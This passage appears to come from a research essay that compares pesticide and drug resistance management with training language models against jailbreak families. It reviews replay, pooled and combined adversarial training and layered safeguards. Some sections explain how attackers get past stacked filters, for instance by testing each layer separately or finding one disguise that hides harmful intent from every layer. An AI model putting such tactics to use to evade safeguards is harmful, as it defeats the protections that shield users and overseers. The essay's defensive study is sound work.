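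The mosaic did at least as well as rotation throughout, because rotation periodically brings back the failed insecticide and uses nothing else until the next switch. A computer search for the mosaic that worked best over 12 years produced a plan that practically abandoned the old insecticide, used the new one at about half coverage for three years and then raised it to 99%. In the main example, this plan reduced the mosquito population by 41%, but a strain adapted to the new insecticide became established after 3.9 years. A plan that increased the new insecticide more gradually reduced the population slightly less, by 38%, but delayed that strain until 4.9 years.

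In a supplementary case with two new insecticides, one stronger than the other, Kezeta-Bondja and colleagues conclude that using one until resistance reaches a critical level and then adding the other seems to work better than deploying both at once in a mosaic. Simple rotation did not always beat an even mosaic. When rotation began with the weaker insecticide and mutations had moderate effects, it beat the mosaic if switches came every two or three years, but not if they came every year. When it began with the stronger one, the mosaic did as well or better.

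The model also assumes strong cross-resistance. It puts resistance to all the insecticides on a single scale, so a mosquito that becomes more resistant to one becomes more resistant to the others. The researchers acknowledge that this may not hold for insecticides in general. The result about the failed product is probably the safest to apply to jailbreaks, because a developer gains little by going back to a defence that attackers already know how to beat.

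### Four image attacks in turn

Developers often train against attacks in sequence without planning to. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes defenders of language models as mainly reactive, patching each new attack method after attackers find it. The most detailed test of what happens to the earlier patches comes from image classifiers.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They began with one attack and then introduced three more, fine-tuning the same model each time. Two of the attacks make small changes to pixel values, one with a limit on the total change to the image and the other with a limit on the change to any one pixel. A third warps the image slightly, and a fourth shifts its colours. The main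 measure was the share of test images that the model classified correctly under all four attacks. This is the counterpart of the at-least-one ASR, except that higher is better.

In the simplest version, each round of fine-tuning used only the newest attack. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, after each round.

| Latest training | Limited total change | Warping | Limited change per pixel | Recolouring | Worst of the four |
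|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited total change | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| Warping | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| Limited change per pixel | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| Recolouring | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |

After four rounds of training, the model was right only 2.49% of the time against the worst attack, hardly better than after the first round. Most of the loss was in accuracy on warped images, which rose to 54.5% and then fell to 3.9%, almost back to where it started. Robustness to the first attack also fell when the model trained on warping, but it recovered fully when the model trained on the other kind of pixel change. Whether a model stays robust to an attack therefore depends on which attacks it trains on next, and training on a similar attack can restore lost robustness.

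The model lost its ability to handle warped images even though the right answer was the same under every image attack, since a warped photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. This is a reason to doubt that jailbreak families will reinforce one another just because refusal is the right response to all of them.

### Replay, regularisation and training from scratch

Replay prevented most of the forgetting. In the strongest version, the researchers applied every known attack to each training image and trained on the one that did the most harm. This gave 36.02% accuracy against the worst attack, close to the 37.44% from training a new model on all four attacks from the start. A version that needed less computation used one attack per batch of images, choosing the attacks with the highest error rates more often.

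Dai and colleagues also added a regulariser, a penalty that discourages the model from reacting strongly to any attack. The idea comes from a bound on how far a model's losses under two attacks can differ. If attack 1 is the more damaging, then with high probability

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2 \;\le\; M\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big) + D$$

where *d*₁(*x*ᵢ) and *d*₂(*x*ᵢ) are the greatest distances that each attack can move the model's raw scores for image *x*ᵢ. *M* is a limit on how sharply the loss responds to those scores, and *D* allows for the finite sample of *n* images. If neither attack can move the scores far, neither can be much more damaging than the other. The researchers therefore added the average distance for the attack in use, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the training loss.

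The next table compares the methods after all four attacks. The first order is the one described above. The second is limited change per pixel, warping, recolouring, then limited total change. The last two columns are for the first order, and the hours include the initial training.

| Method | Worst attack, first order | Worst attack, second order | Unaltered images | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
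| Newest attack only | 2.49% | 15.78% | 90.4% | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, regularised | 19.20% | 24.19% | 90.5% | 27.9 |
| Replay, one attack per batch | 29.44% | 37.23% | 86.6% | 15.7 |
| Replay, one attack per batch, regularised | 34.92% | 38.24% | 87.6% | 26.9 |
| Replay, worst attack for each image | 36.02% | 41.48% | 83.6% | 26.8 |
| From scratch, random attack per batch | 30.76% | no order | 86.3% | 13.2 |
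| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 37.44% | no order | 84.3% | 61.1 |

The hours are approximate, as the paper also gives 55.5 for the last method, but they still show why a developer might prefer fine-tuning to starting again. Replay with the worst attack came within two points of the best model trained from scratch and took less than half the time. Replay with one attack per batch, however, was slightly slower and slightly less accurate in the first order than training from scratch with a random attack per batch, which is a form of pooled training. Fine-tuning saves time mainly when attacks arrive one by one, because the alternative is to train a new model after each. The researchers estimate that this would take 44 hours in total, compared with about 17 for fine-tuning.

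Regularisation helped most where forgetting was worst. When the model went from the first attack to warping, its accuracy on the first attack fell by 7.6 points instead of 24.3. After training on only the first attack, the regularised model was right 31.3% of the time against the worst of the four, compared with 1.2% without the penalty in the loss function. The unregularised model scored below 31.3% even after training on all four attacks in the same order with one replayed attack per batch.

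These gains varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, regularised replay averaged 58.9% accuracy over the four attacks, compared with 54.5% for the best model trained from scratch. Training from scratch did better on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Regularisation generally didn't help on CIFAR-100.

### Which attack to start with

Every fine-tuning method in the table did better in the second order. With replay of the worst attack, the model scored 41.48%, compared with 37.44% for the best model trained from scratch. Training longer on the newest attack alone didn't make up for a lack of replay. Accuracy in the second order fell from 15.78% to 10.71% when each round went from 10 passes through the data to 25.

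The starting attack probably explains part of the difference. A model trained only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel was already right 11.9% of the time against the worst of the four attacks, compared with 1.2% for a model trained only on attacks that limit the total change. On ImageNette, the figures were 50.3% and 3.2%. Training on the per-pixel attack alone gave a more robust model there than starting with the total-change attack and going through all four with replay of the worst attack, which reached 41.4%.

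Testing two of the 24 possible orders isn't enough to tell how much the first attack matters compared with the order of the rest. Dai and colleagues call the choice of a starting attack an interesting open question, and suggest picking the one most representative of the attacks a model will face later. They have some of the data needed to study this, because in another experiment they fine-tuned ImageNette models on 144 combinations of a first and a second attack, including pairs in both orders. They report how regularisation changed the results, but not how the two orders compared.

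The most representative family would be the one with the highest average transfer in the matrix described earlier. Starting with it differs from starting with the newest or most common jailbreak. Measuring transfer might therefore be worthwhile even for a developer who plans to train on every family eventually.

### Forgetting is not receding resistance

Robustness to warping rose during training and fell afterwards, much as insects' resistance rises during spraying and falls when it stops, but the causes differ. Resistance falls because of competition between insects. A model's weights do not change without training, so it loses robustness only when another round of training changes the weights that the robustness depended on.

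A little calculus shows when this happens. Let *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ be the gradients of the model's loss on an earlier attack family *i* and a new family *j*, and let η be the size of a training step. A small step that lowers the loss on the new family changes the loss on the earlier one by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_i \approx -\eta\,(g_i\cdot g_j)$$

If the gradients for the old and new families point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on the new family also lowers the loss on the old one, which is called transfer. If they point in opposing directions, the loss on the old family rises, which is called forgetting. Order matters because each gradient depends on the current weights, so a model that has already trained on role play may respond differently to suffixes than one that hasn't.

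Replay adds the old family's gradient to the step, so the change becomes

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_i \approx -\eta\,\big(g_i\cdot g_j + \lVert g_i\rVert^2\big)$$

The term that replay adds can only lower the loss on the old family. It is largest when the model handles that family badly, which may be why replaying the attacks with the highest error rates works well. Replay can still fail if the gradients conflict strongly enough to outweigh the added term.

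A farmer rests a product so that resistance to it will fade, but a developer who stops training on an attack family risks losing the robustness that earlier training produced, and so has to keep returning to it. Alternating families in short turns is a crude form of replay, and should approach pooled training as the turns get shorter. If rotation beats sequence in training, it will be because the model trains on each family again at regular intervals.

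Developers are well placed to use replay because they can keep old attacks on file. The time it takes depends on the method. In the image experiment, trying every known attack on each image took 4.0 hours per round with two attacks and 8.5 hours with four, while choosing one attack per batch took about 2.3 hours in either case. Some developers may prefer to avoid continued training and restart from the original model, as one method for lifelong safety alignment does.

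### The missing test on language models

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for jailbreaks, in which researchers would train copies of a language model on the same attack families in different orders, then compare how well each copy resists all the families. Papers on "continual", "sequential" and "curriculum" safety training mostly address other problems.

In much of this work, the later training isn't about safety at all. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, studied companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. The model first learns to refuse harmful requests and then learns the customer's task, such as school maths or programming, and the danger is that it forgets the refusals. The best of several methods was a form of replay that stores more than old examples. It also keeps *z*, the raw scores that the safe model gave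 to each possible next word, and adds a penalty to the loss on the customer's data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2$$

Here *x* is a stored harmful request, *f*_θ(*x*) is the current model's scores for it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The stored scores record both the safe model's refusal and how strongly its scores favored refusing. In principle, the method would work just as well for stored jailbreaks. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) also examines replay as a way to keep a model safe through later fine-tuning.

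A developer can also limit forgetting by choosing the new training data carefully. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples. The success rate of attacks on the model rose from 2.1% to 5.8% when they picked examples with gradients near the median size, compared with 12.7% for examples picked at random and 18.4% for those with the largest gradients. They report that their method holds up under different orders of tasks, but the tasks were ordinary ones, so this is little evidence about the order of attacks.

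Two studies come closer by presenting attacks in turn. *COPA* (2026) trains a model on a succession of prompt-injection variants. Its stated aims are to handle the newest variant, stay robust to earlier ones and resist unseen ones. Its replay buffer favours examples that the model still gets wrong, much like the image classifier's replay of the hardest attacks. However, a model should respond to prompt injection by ignoring the inserted instruction and continuing the user's task, whereas it should refuse a jailbreak.

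*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does use jailbreaks, but it trains a separate guard model that screens prompts before they reach the chatbot. The researchers updated one guard on ten attacks in turn without resetting it. When each update used all the available prompts, the guard reached a 100% defence success rate on all ten. When they stopped each update once the guard blocked 95% of the current attack, the rate was 86% for requests encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and 92% for requests in Zulu. These rates fell below 95% either because the prompts ran out before the guard reached that level or because later updates undid some of the gain. The high scores suggest that a guard can learn many families in succession, but a guard has an easier task than a chatbot. The researchers also tried only one order, so their results can't establish whether order matters.

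Curriculum training orders examples by difficulty rather than by attack family. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) builds on the finding that neural networks often learn better when easy examples come before hard ones, and describes this approach as underexplored in safety training. Difficulty and attack family may be correlated, since a plain request is easier to refuse than an elaborate role play. But a curriculum could still mix all the families at each level of difficulty instead of training on one after another.

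Developers could also avoid forgetting by leaving the weights unchanged. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a system that turns the jailbreaks a model encounters into written safety rules, stores them outside the model, and uses them when answering later prompts. A new rule can't overwrite an old one the way a weight change can, but a long list of rules might still contain conflicts or cause over-refusal.

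A reasonable first guess from the image results is that training only on the newest jailbreak family would cause the most forgetting, replay would prevent much of it, and the first family would affect the final result. The size of these effects could be very different for chatbots, because the image classifier learned its robustness almost from nothing, while much of a chatbot's robustness may come from a general tendency to refuse, as the attention-head results suggest. If so, a chatbot may forget less when training moves from one family to the next, but lose more robustness at once if later training weakens that tendency.

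### When order builds breadth

HIV vaccine researchers deliberately choose the order of exposures to make an adapting system, here the immune system, respond more generally. HIV mutates so quickly that most antibodies recognise only some strains, so researchers hope to produce broadly neutralising antibodies, which attack parts of the virus that hardly vary. The body refines its antibodies through a small-scale version of evolution, in which the B cells that make them mutate and compete, and those that bind best to the target tend to survive.

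In *Manipulating the Selection Forces during Affinity Maturation to Generate Cross-Reactive HIV Antibodies* (2015), Wang, Mata-Fink and colleagues simulated how B cells respond to several variants of a viral protein. When the variants were presented together in a cocktail, few cell lineages came to bind well to all of them, because a mutation that improved binding to one variant could weaken binding to another. When the variants were presented one after another, cells could adapt to the first before facing the next, and the later variants favoured cells that bound to the part all the variants shared. Experiments in mice with variants of the HIV protein gp120 supported the prediction that a sequence would produce broader antibodies than a cocktail.

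Early human trials have since tested the first steps of such a sequence. Leggat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination induces HIV broadly neutralizing antibody precursors in humans*, gave volunteers a protein designed to activate the rare B cells that can eventually make one class of these antibodies. It activated those cells in 35 of 36 recipients. Willis, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2025), in *Vaccination with mRNA-encoded nanoparticles drives early maturation of HIV bnAb precursors in humans*, followed a similar first vaccine with a different booster, and the antibodies developed further towards the broadly neutralizing kind. Neither trial produced a working HIV vaccine or compared the sequence with a cocktail, so the evidence that order helps still comes mainly from the simulation and the mice.

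The conflict within a cocktail resembles pooled training in which the gradients of different attack families oppose each other. In that case, training on one family first might help a model find a general solution that it would miss if it trained on all the families at once. The image classifier provides slight evidence for this, since training in the second order with replay gave better results than training on everything from the start.

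But the immune system keeps many lineages of cells, so some that responded to an earlier vaccine survive as memory cells while others adapt to the next one. A model has a single set of weights, so a developer who copied the vaccine schedule without replaying earlier examples could make the model forget the first step while training it on the second. Vaccine designers also choose each protein to build on the last, whereas a developer who patches jailbreaks as they appear is following an order that attackers chose.

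## Mixtures: several treatments at once, several attacks at once

Rotating treatments gives a farmer little benefit over using them in sequence. Mixtures, which apply two treatments to the same individual at once, do better in most comparisons, and we can check whether the reason also holds for jailbreaks. Putting several safeguards in front of one model works much like a pesticide mixture. Training a model on several attack families works differently, though it has its own benefits.

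### Redundant kill

Suppose one insect in 10,000 resists insecticide A, and one in 10,000 resists insecticide B. If a farmer with ten million insects sprays only A, about 1,000 resistant insects survive to breed. If the farmer sprays both, B kills nearly all the insects that resist A, and A kills nearly all those that resist B. If the two resistances are independent, only one insect in 100 million has both, so there is about a one in ten chance that any of the farmer's insects do. Entomologists call this redundant kill, since either insecticide alone would kill most of the insects, and the second matters only for the few that would survive the first.

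Even partial cross-resistance reduces this gain. If one in 100 of the insects that resist A also resists B, then one in a million survives both, 100 times as many as if the two resistances were independent. If all the insects that resist A also resist B, one in 10,000 survives, and the mixture works no better than A alone.

Doctors combine drugs for the same reason. When they began treating tuberculosis with streptomycin in the 1940s, many patients who took it alone developed resistant infections, and adding a second drug made this much less common. Standard tuberculosis treatment now starts with four drugs. HIV mutates so quickly that early treatment with a single drug often failed within months, but the three-drug combinations that doctors adopted in the 1990s can suppress the virus for decades. A combination protects poorly if the patient's strain already resists some of the drugs, because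 fewer drugs are then working against it.

An effective combination of HIV drugs also stops the virus from multiplying, so few new mutants arise. Developers have no equivalent advantage, because attackers can keep writing new prompts however many a model refuses.

### Why redundant kill isn't the whole explanation

Madgwick and Kanitz object that redundant kill ignores what the second product does to susceptible insects. Let *x* be the share of insects that the spray reaches, and *m* the share of susceptible insects that one product kills among those it reaches. Under a mixture, the chances of survival for an insect that resists one product (*w*ᵣ) and for one that resists neither (*w*ₛ) are

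$$w_r = 1-xm \qquad\qquad w_s = 1-x\big(1-(1-m)^2\big)$$

Resistance spreads faster the larger *w*ᵣ is compared with *w*ₛ. The second product lowers *w*ᵣ (redundant kill), which slows resistance. But it also lowers *w*ₛ by killing susceptible insects that the first product missed, which Madgwick and Kanitz call additional kill. This speeds up resistance because resistant insects then have fewer competitors.

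The table applies their formulas to two identical products, with one insect in a billion resistant to each at the start. It gives the number of generations until half the insects are resistant. For the sequence, this is the total for both products.

| Insects the spray reaches | Susceptible insects each product kills on contact | A until it fails, then B | A and B as a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
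| 50% | 90% | 69 | 243 |
| 50% | 50% | 144 | 114 |
| 90% | 90% | 25 | 37 |
| 100% | 90% | 18 | 9 |

The mixture lasts three and a half times as long as the sequence in the top row and half as long in the bottom row. When the spray reaches every insect, an insect that resists A is ten times as likely to survive as a susceptible one, whether the farmer uses A alone (100% versus 10%) or with B (10% versus 1%). Resistance to each product therefore spreads as fast as it would if that product were used alone, and both products fail together. The mixture's advantage depends on some insects escaping the spray, because most of these are susceptible and keep resistance diluted.

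With weak products, as in the second row, the mixture fails sooner but kills 37.5% of susceptible insects per generation instead of 25%. Madgwick and Kanitz therefore propose multiplying the level of control by the time it lasts. By that measure, the mixture in the second row does about 18% better, and mixtures do better at any level of effectiveness as long as the spray reaches no more than half of the insects. Mixtures also last longer than sequences if the farmer adjusts the dose or coverage so that both strategies kill the same share of susceptible insects.

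Finally, Madgwick and Kanitz tuned each strategy to last exactly 100 generations and found that mixtures always killed more insects. They conclude that mixtures are better in theory but not necessarily in practice, where a two-product formula may cost more than it saves.

### How mixtures fare in other simulations

Most modellers have reached the same conclusion. *Optimal management strategy of insecticide resistance under various insect life histories* (Sudo, Takahashi and colleagues, 2017) cites a review by the REX Consortium, a research group that studies resistance to drugs and pesticides. Mixtures beat rotation in 14 of the 16 theoretical papers reviewed, while one paper found the opposite and one was indeterminate. Sudo and colleagues say that most field researchers remain sceptical, partly because a mixture seems to increase the pressure on insects to evolve resistance, while rotation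 seems to reduce it.

Their own simulations covered many insect life histories. Mixtures did best when the insecticide left some susceptible insects alive, or when part of the population moved between treated and untreated fields before mating. Rotation did best in some cases where the insecticide was highly effective and adults both dispersed and were exposed to it before mating. The simulations assumed that separate genes control resistance to each insecticide, which excludes cross-resistance.

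Hobbs and colleagues relaxed that assumption in their 2023 study of mosquitoes. In their simulations, resistance comes from many genes with small effects, and resistance to one insecticide can raise or lower resistance to the other. They ran sequences, rotations and mixtures under 220,000 sets of assumptions. Each run ended when no usable insecticide was left, which generally meant that more than 10% of mosquitoes survived a standard test, or after 500 generations, about 50 years.

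When the two insecticides had identical properties, the mixture never failed before the other strategies, whatever the level of cross-resistance. In 63% of cases all three strategies lasted equally long, often because they reached the time limit. The mixture outlasted both others in 34% of cases.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest two reasons why cross-resistance didn't spoil the mixture, even though it weakens redundant kill. First, cross-resistance also makes sequences and rotations fail sooner, because using one insecticide breeds resistance to the one in reserve. Second, their mixture contained a full dose of each insecticide, so it killed more mosquitoes. Cross-resistance may therefore make a mixture less effective without making the alternatives any better. Hobbs and colleagues still advise choosing insecticides with as little cross-resistance as possible.

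Mixtures occasionally lost when the two insecticides differed, mostly when resistance to one was much higher at the start or when one lost its effect much faster. A mixture counted as failed once either component failed, even if the other still worked. The results apply only to full doses, and the researchers warn that mixed products are expensive, which tempts buyers and makers to reduce the doses.

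### Herbicide mixtures on farms

Some of the best field evidence on mixtures comes from weeds. *Managing the evolution of herbicide resistance* (2016) examined records from 105 grain farms in Illinois, where the weed waterhemp was becoming resistant to glyphosate. Resistance was most common where farmers sprayed glyphosate often, used few kinds of herbicide in a year and changed herbicides a lot from one year to the next. It was less common where they mixed herbicides in the same spray. Hospital trials of cycling didn't test mixtures, since they compared rotation with a mosaic.

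*Slowing the Evolution of Weed Resistance to Herbicides* (Hager, 2015), written by a weed scientist who worked on the study, reports that fields that received an average of 2.5 modes of action per spray were 83 times less likely to develop resistant waterhemp within four to six years than fields that received 1.5. A mode of action is a biochemical way of killing the plant. Hager stresses that mixing works only if every herbicide in the mixture kills the weed by itself. The apparent harm from rotation is harder to interpret, because farmers who find resistant weeds have a reason to change herbicides.

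Many farmers began mixing herbicides after the study. Eight years later, Hager warned in the University of Illinois' *Tank-mixing herbicides may not be enough to avoid herbicide resistance* that they were relying on mixtures too heavily. Waterhemp had become resistant to at least seven modes of action, and some populations resisted herbicides they had never been exposed to. The study had covered only target-site resistance, in which a mutation changes the molecule that the herbicide attacks. Weeds can also produce more of the enzymes that break herbicides down, and Hager knew of no data on whether mixtures delay that kind of resistance.

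Comont, Lowe and colleagues (2020) had already found signs that mixtures may encourage generalist resistance. For *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off*, they collected seed of the weed blackgrass from 132 English wheat fields, tested the plants against three herbicides and compared the results with each field's spraying history. In 79% of the populations, at least a fifth of the plants survived each herbicide. They also measured how common target-site mutations were and how much the plants made of a protein linked to herbicide breakdown.

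Fields where herbicides had been mixed more had fewer target-site mutations, a specialist defence, but higher levels of the protein that marks a generalist defence. Target-site mutations explained nearly all of the resistance to cycloxydim, and fields with more mixing had less resistance to it. Both mechanisms mattered for the other two herbicides, where the two effects seemed to cancel out and mixing made no detectable difference.

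This is a correlation, but Comont and colleagues cite experiments that point the same way. In the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a combination of two antibiotics selected for resistance to many drugs, while either antibiotic alone selected for narrower resistance. Single-celled algae responded similarly to mixed herbicides. When a single trait can defeat every component of a mixture, the mixture selects for that trait.

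### Stacked resistance genes in crops

Plant breeders create a mixture by stacking several resistance genes in one variety. Rimbaud and colleagues compared stacking two genes with growing two single-gene varieties in alternate periods, in different fields, or side by side in the same field. They ran 180,000 simulations of rust fungi spreading over about 150 fields for 48 years, in which each gene gave complete protection until the fungus acquired a matching mutation. They call the side-by-side arrangement a mixture, but in this report it is a fine-grained mosaic, because each plant has only one gene.

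When each mutation had a one in ten million chance per spore, the fungus never overcame the stack. When the chance was one in 10,000, the stack lasted all 48 years in 30% of runs and more than one season in most of the rest, while nearly every run of the other strategies lost both genes within the first season.

The stack did worse on another measure, how often a "superpathogen" able to defeat both genes became established. With the higher mutation rate and no fitness cost, this happened in almost every run, whatever the strategy. When each mutation made the fungus 75% less able to infect unprotected plants, a superpathogen became established in 49% of runs with the stack and 41% with rotation, but only about 10% with either kind of mosaic. This is probably because a strain that defeats one gene can already infect many plants in a mosaic, so it gains less from defeating the other, while on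 a stacked variety a strain gains nothing unless it defeats both.

Experiments of this kind are rare. *Pyramiding, alternating or mixing* tested two genes that protect plants against root-knot nematodes, which are parasitic worms. Combining both genes in one plant worked best, followed by alternating them, then growing the two varieties together, and finally using one gene repeatedly. The plants with both genes also trapped worms and reduced the number in the soil by up to 90%. The two genes work differently, and being able to overcome one doesn't help the worms overcome the other.

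Jailbreaks resemble the harder case in the simulations, because attackers search for new methods deliberately and lose nothing by keeping a jailbreak they aren't using. Stacking separate protections might still delay attackers, but the simulations suggest that they would eventually find a way to defeat all of them.

### Pooled training and combined attacks

*MIXAT* comes close to directly testing whether a model learns more from several attacks in one example than from the same attacks in separate examples. It uses two kinds of attack. One rewrites a request persuasively, using any of 40 strategies, and the other is a continuous attack on the numerical representation of the words.

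In pooled training, each batch of examples carried one kind of attack or the other. In combined training, the researchers applied the continuous attack to requests that they had already reworded. If ℛ(*x*) is the set of rewordings of a request *x*, and δ is a numerical change no larger than ε, the two sets of possible attacks are

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{pooled}} = \mathcal{R}(x)\,\cup\,\{x+\delta\} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{A}_{\text{combined}} = \{x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x)\}$$

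Pooled training covers the rewordings themselves and the area around the original request, while combined training covers the area around every rewording. By default, combined training used reworded requests in half of the batches and plain requests in the other half, and applied continuous attacks to all of them. In another version, 10% of the examples had optimised suffixes as well as continuous attacks.

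The researchers tested each model on 40 harmful requests, asked both directly and with six kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the at-least-one ASR and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered.

| Training | Zephyr-7B: at-least-one ASR | Zephyr-7B: harmless prompts answered | Llama-3-8B: at-least-one ASR | Llama-3-8B: harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 100% | 98.8% | 90% | 98.0% |
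| Suffixes only | 77.5% | 33.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Continuous attacks only | 70% | 50.8% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewordings only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70% | 84.4% |
| Pooled | 22.5% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Combined | 15% | 74.0% | 25% | 40.0% |
| Combined, with some suffixes | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15% | 47.6% |

Pooling the two kinds of training made the biggest difference, because each covered a weakness that the other left. On Zephyr, training on rewordings alone cut the success rate of persuasion attacks to 2.5% but left that of suffix attacks at 55%. Training on continuous attacks alone cut the suffix rate to 5% but left the persuasion rate at 40%.

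One single-method defence, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training instead of its input, did nearly as well as pooling. A published version of Llama trained this way had an at-least-one ASR of 40% and answered 63.6% of the harmless prompts, almost twice as many as the pooled version. But the researchers couldn't reproduce that result with the published code. Their attempt on Llama had an at-least-one ASR of 67.5%, and their two attempts on Zephyr had 52.5% and 97.5%.

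Combining the attacks improved on pooling mainly against PAIR, which rewords requests automatically. On Llama, PAIR's success rate fell from 25% with pooled training to 2.5% with combined training. Suffixes succeeded slightly more often with combined training, 22.5% of the time compared with 20%. The pattern was the same on Zephyr. Adding some suffixes to training cut their success rate to 2.5% on both models, but raised Zephyr's training time from about two hours to 16 hours on the same type of processor.

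These results also allow a rough test of the rule that the effects of separate kinds of training multiply. For Zephyr, the rule predicts success rates of 8% for suffixes and 4% for PAIR after pooled training, based on the results of training on each kind of attack alone. The actual rates were 10% and 15%. The suffix prediction is close, but PAIR succeeded on four or five more requests out of 40 than predicted. The gap may be partly because pooled training used each kind of attack in only half of the batches.

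### How firm the *MIXAT* results are

With 40 requests, the difference between 22.5% and 15% on Zephyr is three requests. The researchers also varied the share of reworded examples from 10% to 90%, which gives better evidence. Combined training had the lower at-least-one ASR at eight of the nine settings, and averaged 14% against 38% for pooled training. Models given combined training also answered slightly more of the harmless prompts on average, 59% against 53%, so extra refusals don't explain the advantage. But pooled training at its best setting matched the 15% that combined training reached at its default setting.

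Some of the measurements varied widely by chance. When the researchers ran the attacks three times against the same model trained on continuous attacks, the at-least-one ASR was 70%, 40% and 55%. For the combined version, it ranged only from 12.5% to 17.5%. The table's over-refusal figures are rough, because three models given combined training that differed only in their random seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless prompts.

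The small test set may also have made combined training look more effective than it is. With suffixes and human-written jailbreaks excluded, no attack succeeded against the combined version of Zephyr on the 40 requests. On a larger set of 240 requests, at least one of the same attacks succeeded for 6.7%, still far below the 56.2% for the model trained on continuous attacks.

The paper gives two figures for the default combined version of Zephyr, 15% in its main table and 12.5% in the text, a difference of one request. The lower figure may leave out human-written jailbreaks, since a separate table without them also shows 12.5%.

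How the researchers generated the training attacks mattered more than this discrepancy. In a version that used less compute, they prepared all the attacks in advance against the original model instead of generating them against the model as it changed. The at-least-one ASR rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama. Llama was then less robust than after pooled training with fresh attacks. A developer who combines attacks from a fixed archive could therefore lose most of the benefit of combining them.

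Combined training also worked on other models, though less well on Mistral-7B. The at-least-one ASR was 15% on Qwen2.5-14B, 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B and 12.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but 52.5% on Mistral-7B, where suffixes still succeeded 40% of the time. Scores on multiple-choice exams hardly changed, but Llama's score for general helpfulness fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100, slightly lower than with pooled training.

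Nobody can type a continuous attack, so the combined examples contained only one attack family that a real attacker could use. Even in the version with suffixes, the researchers added suffixes to some requests and persuasive wording to others. They also didn't test attacks that combine two families in one prompt, as many real jailbreaks do. We don't yet know whether training on, say, reworded requests with suffixes protects better than training on each separately.

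### An attacker needs only one family that works

The success of pooled and combined training has little to do with redundant kill. An insect has to survive every poison in a mixture, whereas an attacker can choose whichever family works best. When a prompt has to get past several independent safeguards, the shares of attacks that they let through multiply, so each extra safeguard helps the defender. If an attacker can instead try several families against one model, and family *j* succeeds on a share *q*ⱼ of requests, then the share of requests for which at least one works, again assuming independence, is

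$$1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_n)$$

If ten jailbreak families each succeed on 10% of requests, independently of one another, an attacker who tries all ten gets harmful answers to 65% of requests. In practice the families overlap, because some requests are easier than others. For Zephyr with pooled training, the formula that assumes independence gives 36%, but the measured rate was 22.5%. The combined rate is always at least as high as the success rate of the best single family. Zephyr trained only on suffixes blocked every suffix attack in the test, but persuasion still succeeded on 65% of requests.

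Variety in training is therefore useful because it leaves fewer jailbreak families that work, but it doesn't make one protection back up another. The counterpart of redundant kill is independent layers that all apply to the same exchange, such as the model's own refusals, a classifier that screens prompts and another that screens answers. A jailbreak that gets past one layer still has to get past the others.

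Layered safeguards have to meet the same conditions as pesticides used in a mixture. Each layer has to be effective by itself, as Hager says of herbicides, because a layer that attackers can already get past adds only running costs and over-refusal. The layers also have to fail on different prompts, an assumption that Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of seven safeguards did not support. Harmless prompts have to pass every layer too, so three layers that each wrongly block 5% of them, independently of one another, would together block about 14%.

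Madgwick and Kanitz's objection matters here because every prompt sent to a protected model meets every layer, as in the bottom row of the table of generations. If each of two independent layers stops 90% of attacks, a method that reliably defeats one of them raises the attacker's success rate from 1% to 10%. The attacker can see that improvement, keep the method and start work on the other layer. If the remaining layer stopped everything, the attacker would see no improvement. Adding a leaky layer still blocks more attacks from the start, which is the equivalent of additional kill, but it does less than a perfect layer would to slow down an attacker who learns from each attempt.

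Attackers learn even faster if they can tell which layer stopped them. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 gets past each of two independent layers. An attacker who sees only whether the whole attempt succeeded would need about 100 million random tries to get past both, but one who can test each layer separately and then join the two solutions in one prompt would need about 20,000. Insects can't divide up the problem like this, so layers will probably fail sooner than we would expect from redundant kill. Developers can preserve some of the benefit of layering by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a prompt.

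Comont and colleagues' findings suggest another risk. If all the layers rely on similar signs of harmful intent, attackers have a strong incentive to look for one disguise that hides those signs from every layer. More layers of the same kind would increase that incentive without making the disguise much harder to find.

A single model could in principle have some redundancy if training gave it several separate protections that would each stop the same prompt. This would be the closest equivalent of a stacked crop variety. Attack success rates can't reveal this redundancy, because a refusal looks the same whether one protection or three would have stopped the prompt. Researchers would have to disable one protection at a time and check whether the model still refused, and *MIXAT* didn't include such a test.

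## Refuges: would leaving some attacks untrained slow attackers down?

The biology of insect refuges doesn't support the idea that a developer would gain from deliberately leaving an attack family out of training. Farmers who leave some insects untreated can keep an insecticide working for decades, but such a refuge works through mating, and attackers only copy attacks. A better argument for leaving a family out is that attackers who already have something that works have less reason to search for more.

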